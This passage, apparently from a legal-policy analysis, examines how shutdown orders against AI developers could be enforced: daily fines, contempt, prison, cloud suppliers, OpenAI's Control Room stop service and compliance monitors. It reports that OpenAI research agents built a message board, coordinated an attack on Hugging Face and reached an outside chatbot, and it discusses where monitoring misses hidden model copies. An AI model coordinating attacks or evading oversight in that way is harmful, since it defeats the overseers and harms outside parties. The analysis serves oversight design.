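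If the business ignored the committee, the foundation could replace its directors. An attorney general could probably also ask a court to enforce OpenAI's undertakings. Delaware courts generally don't second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, so the judge could check what the committee had decided and whether OpenAI had obeyed, without having to decide whether the model was dangerous. This comes close to enforcement without reopening the merits, and it requires no AI statute.

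The arrangement has a weakness that the contract with the hospital association avoids. The committee's members are directors of the foundation, and mostly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the business. The foundation could replace the committee's members or narrow its role. Jennings's terms entitle her to advance notice of significant changes in governance but do not let her veto them. To block a change, she would have to persuade a court that it broke OpenAI's undertakings or violated the foundation's charitable purpose.

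Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The undertakings protect the committee's right to decide without requiring any particular decision. If the committee concluded that the hospital model was safe, an attorney general who disagreed would have to sue under another law, as Bonta did over the Hugging Face attack, and prove the danger in court.

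## Fines, injunctions and technical means of compelling compliance

Even if the judge in the hospital case refuses to hear the network expert and rules for the agency, the developer's managers may still decide they are better off disobeying. Fines, contempt and prison can change their minds, or the government can turn to the companies that supply their computers. These measures work only if somebody can switch the model off and somebody else can tell that it is off.

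### Daily fines and daily revenue

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for one violation, $10 million a day, is about 5% of that. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million is about 11%. A company of Anthropic's size could pay either fine for months.

Whether a company profits by refusing an order depends on what it would lose by obeying. Suppose a suspended model brings in a quarter of that revenue, about $46 million a day, and costs half of that to run. A company that left the model on would earn $23 million a day after running costs and pay $10 million a day in fines under the FRONTIER Act. Over 45 days it would gain about $590 million, compared with about $140 million under the AI Kill Switch Act.

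But some customers of a suspended model would move to the same company's other models. If half of them did, obeying the order would cost the company only about $12 million a day. The company would then gain very little by refusing under the FRONTIER Act, and would lose about $8 million a day by refusing under the AI Kill Switch Act.

These figures assume that the government always sues and always wins the maximum, so they understate the incentive to delay. The company also earns revenue now but pays the fine only after a court case, and it keeps customers who might otherwise have left for good. A fine for a single violation is therefore unlikely to deter a very large developer that expects to gain by delaying.

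The total would rise if a court counted more than one violation per day. The House text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't explain how to count different breaches on the same day. A developer that kept two suspended models open through three channels each might have committed six violations. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that ignored the order and its three accompanying duties (preserving data, notifying users and confirming compliance) might owe four fines, though it would argue that the bill sets one daily maximum for all of them.

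| Violations on one day | Maximum fine | Share of Anthropic's daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One, FRONTIER Act | $10 million | 5% |
| One, AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million | 11% |
| Six, FRONTIER Act | $60 million | 32% |
| Four, AI Kill Switch Act | $80 million | 43% |

The government would have to prove 19 violations a day under the FRONTIER Act before the maximum fine exceeded Anthropic's revenue. It could reach that number by counting every answer the model gave as a separate violation, but a thousand answers would then carry a maximum fine of $10 billion, and a judge would probably conclude that Congress had not intended that.

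A fixed maximum is also much harsher on small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that earned $100 million a year could owe 36 times its daily revenue. Congress could instead set the maximum at a multiple of what the suspended model earned that day. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act lists factors for setting a fine, including earlier violations and whether the company reported the breach itself. The list omits the profit from disobeying, although a catch-all clause would let the Secretary consider it.

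### Contempt of court

A judge who has granted an injunction can exceed these limits, because the bill's maximum does not apply to fines for contempt. In *United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court told judges setting such fines to consider the harm that further disobedience would cause, whether the fine would bring about compliance, and how much the defendant could afford. A judge could start at $50 million and double the fine each day, so the fine for the third day would be $200 million, more than Anthropic's daily revenue.

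*Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994) limits how a judge may use fines to enforce an injunction. A Virginia judge had ordered a striking union to obey a long list of rules and set a fine for each breach. The fines came to more than $64 million. The Supreme Court held that the $52 million payable to the state and two counties was criminal punishment, so the union should have had a jury trial. The Court distinguished these fines from a daily fine that lasts only until someone obeys a court's order. A daily fine for failing to switch off one model fits that description well, since the developer can end it at any moment by complying. An injunction with forty rules about safe testing looks more like the one in *Bagwell*.

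Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court appoint another person to do a specific act that a party has refused to do, at that party's expense. The judge could therefore send an engineer to switch off the hospital model. The engineer would need help from the developer's staff, because an outsider is unlikely to know which of many thousands of machines are running the model.

### Prison for individuals

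Under the FRONTIER Act, a person who willfully broke an emergency order could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to ten years in prison. The AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty.

A company may find a way to pay an executive's fine, but she would have to serve a jail sentence herself. The threat of jail also gives every engineer who knows about the order a reason to refuse to help violate it. Since keeping a large model running takes many engineers, their refusal could stop a defiant company faster than fining it would.

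Prosecution is slow. The government has to prove willfulness beyond a reasonable doubt, and the trial might come a year after the hospital break-ins that the order was meant to prevent. A judge can jail someone for civil contempt much sooner, but only until they comply. Prosecutors should concentrate on the people who decided to disobey. A junior engineer who misread an order about "derived models" has probably not acted willfully, but may quit rather than risk prosecution.

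### Affiliates and cloud providers

A developer might try to avoid an order by moving its model to a sister company. An order under the FRONTIER Act would usually bind that company too, and each company can owe a separate fine, so the move could double the total fine.

Other companies are bound only if they have "actual notice" of the order and act "in concert or participation" with the developer. Suppose the hospital model runs on machines rented from a cloud company, and the Secretary sends that company a copy of the order at noon on Wednesday. If the company knowingly keeps the suspended model running on Thursday, the Attorney General can sue it too, and it faces the same penalty of $10 million a day and the same mandatory injunction. The Secretary would have to remember to send the copy, because the cloud company might otherwise never hear of a provisional order.

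The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause. A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model might meet the bill's definition of a covered company, and the Secretary could then send it a separate order. Otherwise, the government would first need an injunction against the developer, which under the federal court rules would also bind a cloud company that had actual notice of it and actively helped the developer break it.

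Suppliers are often easier to compel than the developer, because they earn less from the model but face the same penalty. Apple and Google, for example, remained cautious even after the president paused enforcement of the TikTok law, because they feared its penalties. But a supplier may also be an investor, as Amazon is in Anthropic, and then it has its own reasons to help or hurt the developer.

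A cloud company that sells a model through its own service can withdraw the model. If the developer rents machines instead, the cloud company can disconnect them, but it may not know which model each machine is running, so it might have to cut off the whole account, including models that no order covers. The FRONTIER Act protects independent verifiers from some lawsuits but contains no similar protection for a supplier that obeys an order. A cloud company could argue that the law required it to act, but that argument would be weaker if it had disconnected more than the order covered. The order should therefore list the accounts or machines to disconnect.

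If the model runs in the developer's own data center, a cloud company has nothing to disconnect. A court could perhaps order a network provider to cut the building's connection, but that would cut off every service there, and staff inside could still use the model. Chip makers can't be counted on to help either. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, which could help an inspector find a data center but would not show what the chips are running.

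Orders are harder to enforce against models that people can download, and are useful mainly before the developer releases the weights. After release, a website that hosts the file can take it down, and a cloud company can refuse to run copies it recognises, but neither can delete a copy from a stranger's computer. The FRONTIER Act's order extends to modified versions of a suspended model, but a person who downloaded it last month and runs it alone is probably not acting in concert with the developer. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI runs on phones, laptops and private networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

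### The ability to stop a model

Fines can't make a company do something it has no means of doing. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told reporters that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their own systems, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act would create that duty by requiring covered companies to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the duty would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. A company without the required controls could owe up to $2 million a day even if it had never received an emergency order.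 The FRONTIER Act's emergency section has no equivalent, so a developer could find out only when an order arrived that it had no quick way to comply.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder controls, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. An earlier version would suit the clinics that use a suspended model to check prescriptions, provided that version lacked the same dangerous ability.

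OpenAI has built a system of this kind for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, sets out the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a test or a training run, and the job receives a unique number.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the software that runs the model.
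3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, the software refuses the request.

The 35-second delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. OpenAI put the control in this central software because every job needs it to get an answer from the model, whereas researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. A stopped job may continue to run, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, but it gets nothing more from the model, so the design doesn't rely on a misbehaving agent to obey.

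The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives an instruction. In September, when an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot, the company's monitoring caught it and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but staff took about two and a half hours to shut the run down by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A safety order should remove that confusion, because an official has already decided. It should also set a deadline that fits the technology, since a developer with a system like this could hardly claim to need a week to stop a research job. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has separate tools for taking down models the public uses.

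The developer still controls the switch, however fast it is. Congress could let an official send the stop instruction directly, which would make refusal nearly impossible. But this would also give hackers a valuable target and remove the enforcement case, in which a judge can at least check that the order exists, covers the model and has not lapsed. It would be safer if the official's instruction took effect only after a judge approved it, which might add an hour if a judge were on call.

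### Checking that the model is off

An enforcer can combine several ways of checking, and each has a blind spot:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Which model answered, when and for whom | Unlogged activity, or a model running under another name |
| Telemetry, meaning live readings from the machines | Busy chips and moving data | Which model is responsible |
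| On-site inspection | What is running at one site that day | Other sites, and anything restarted later |
| Test questions from outside | Whether the public can still reach the model | Internal use and private customers |
| A resident monitor | Changes over weeks, and what staff know | Anything the company keeps out of the monitor's reach |

An enforcer checking that a model has been suspended would naturally start with the company's logs, but these may be incomplete. OpenAI seems not to have known that its agents had built a message board and worked together to attack Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company later explained it had closely watched only its "highest risk workloads". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's wider monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing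 power as the models it watches. Checking a suspension should take far less computing power, because the enforcer only needs to know whether the model answered, not what it was planning.

A resident monitor works inside the company for weeks or months. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let in staff from four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to some researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They are there to study safety, not to enforce orders, but the terms of their access show where a compliance monitor could face problems.

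Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

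Those limits may be tolerable in a voluntary research project, but they would make a compliance check unreliable. An employee who knows that the hospital model is still running will not say so if the company is told about the conversation beforehand. A monitor enforcing an order should be able to speak to anyone in private, see every list of running jobs and report to the judge without the company's permission.

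The same access could turn the monitor into a second reviewer of the order's merits. After a month inside the company, a monitor will have an opinion about whether the model is dangerous, and one side will want the judge to hear it. The appointment should therefore list the questions the monitor is to answer: whether the model has produced any output since the deadline, for whom, on which machines, and where its copies are. The monitor should send any evidence about the danger to the issuer, who can lift or change the order.

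Courts can limit what a compliance monitor may demand from a company. After a judge found that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices, she appointed a monitor to examine its antitrust compliance program, and Apple complained that he was demanding too much. In 2014 a federal appeals court let him continue, on the understanding that he could demand only documents and interviews relevant to examining that program.

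The FRONTIER Act could blur the line between checking compliance and reopening the merits. It lets Commerce demand an extra assessment from an IVO to find out whether a very large developer has carried out recommended corrections, and Commerce might want to use this power to check a suspension. But a report on whether the developer's safety measures were adequate would bring the merits back into the enforcement case, so Commerce should ask only whether the model is off.

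The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve the model's weights protects evidence and lets the developer restore the model if it wins its case. But it also complicates the inspector's job, because the developer keeps a working copy. A judge could order the developer to encrypt the weights and give the key to a neutral third party. The inspector would then have to account for every other copy, including backups.

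### Models that only the developer uses

A developer's internal use of a model is the hardest case because no customer can report that the model is still running, outsiders can't send it test questions, and there may be no sales to trace. Of the two bills, only the FRONTIER Act seems to cover such a model. Without inspection rules, the government might have the power to stop the model but no way to learn that it was still running.

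Fines are also harder to set because a developer may use an unreleased model to write code or help build the next model, and this work could be worth far more than a day's sales. If six weeks of it put the company ahead of its rivals, it might accept $450 million in fines. Contempt fines that double every day and prison for the managers responsible are better suited to such a company.

A complete ban on internal use would often be a mistake, though, because the developer may need to run the model to repair it. In the hospital case, the developer has to let the model attempt some break-ins to show that its filter works. The order could allow only a short list of numbered test jobs, run on named machines with no internet connection. An inspector could check compliance by comparing that list with the requests that a system like Control Room had allowed, without having to judge whether the filter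 works.

The comparison would still miss a copy that someone had renamed or moved outside the central system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, including all internal uses that involve tools, so some use is unmonitored. Engineers who work near a hidden copy are the people most likely to notice it, so a statute that covers internal use should give them a private way to reach the enforcer and protect them from dismissal for using it.
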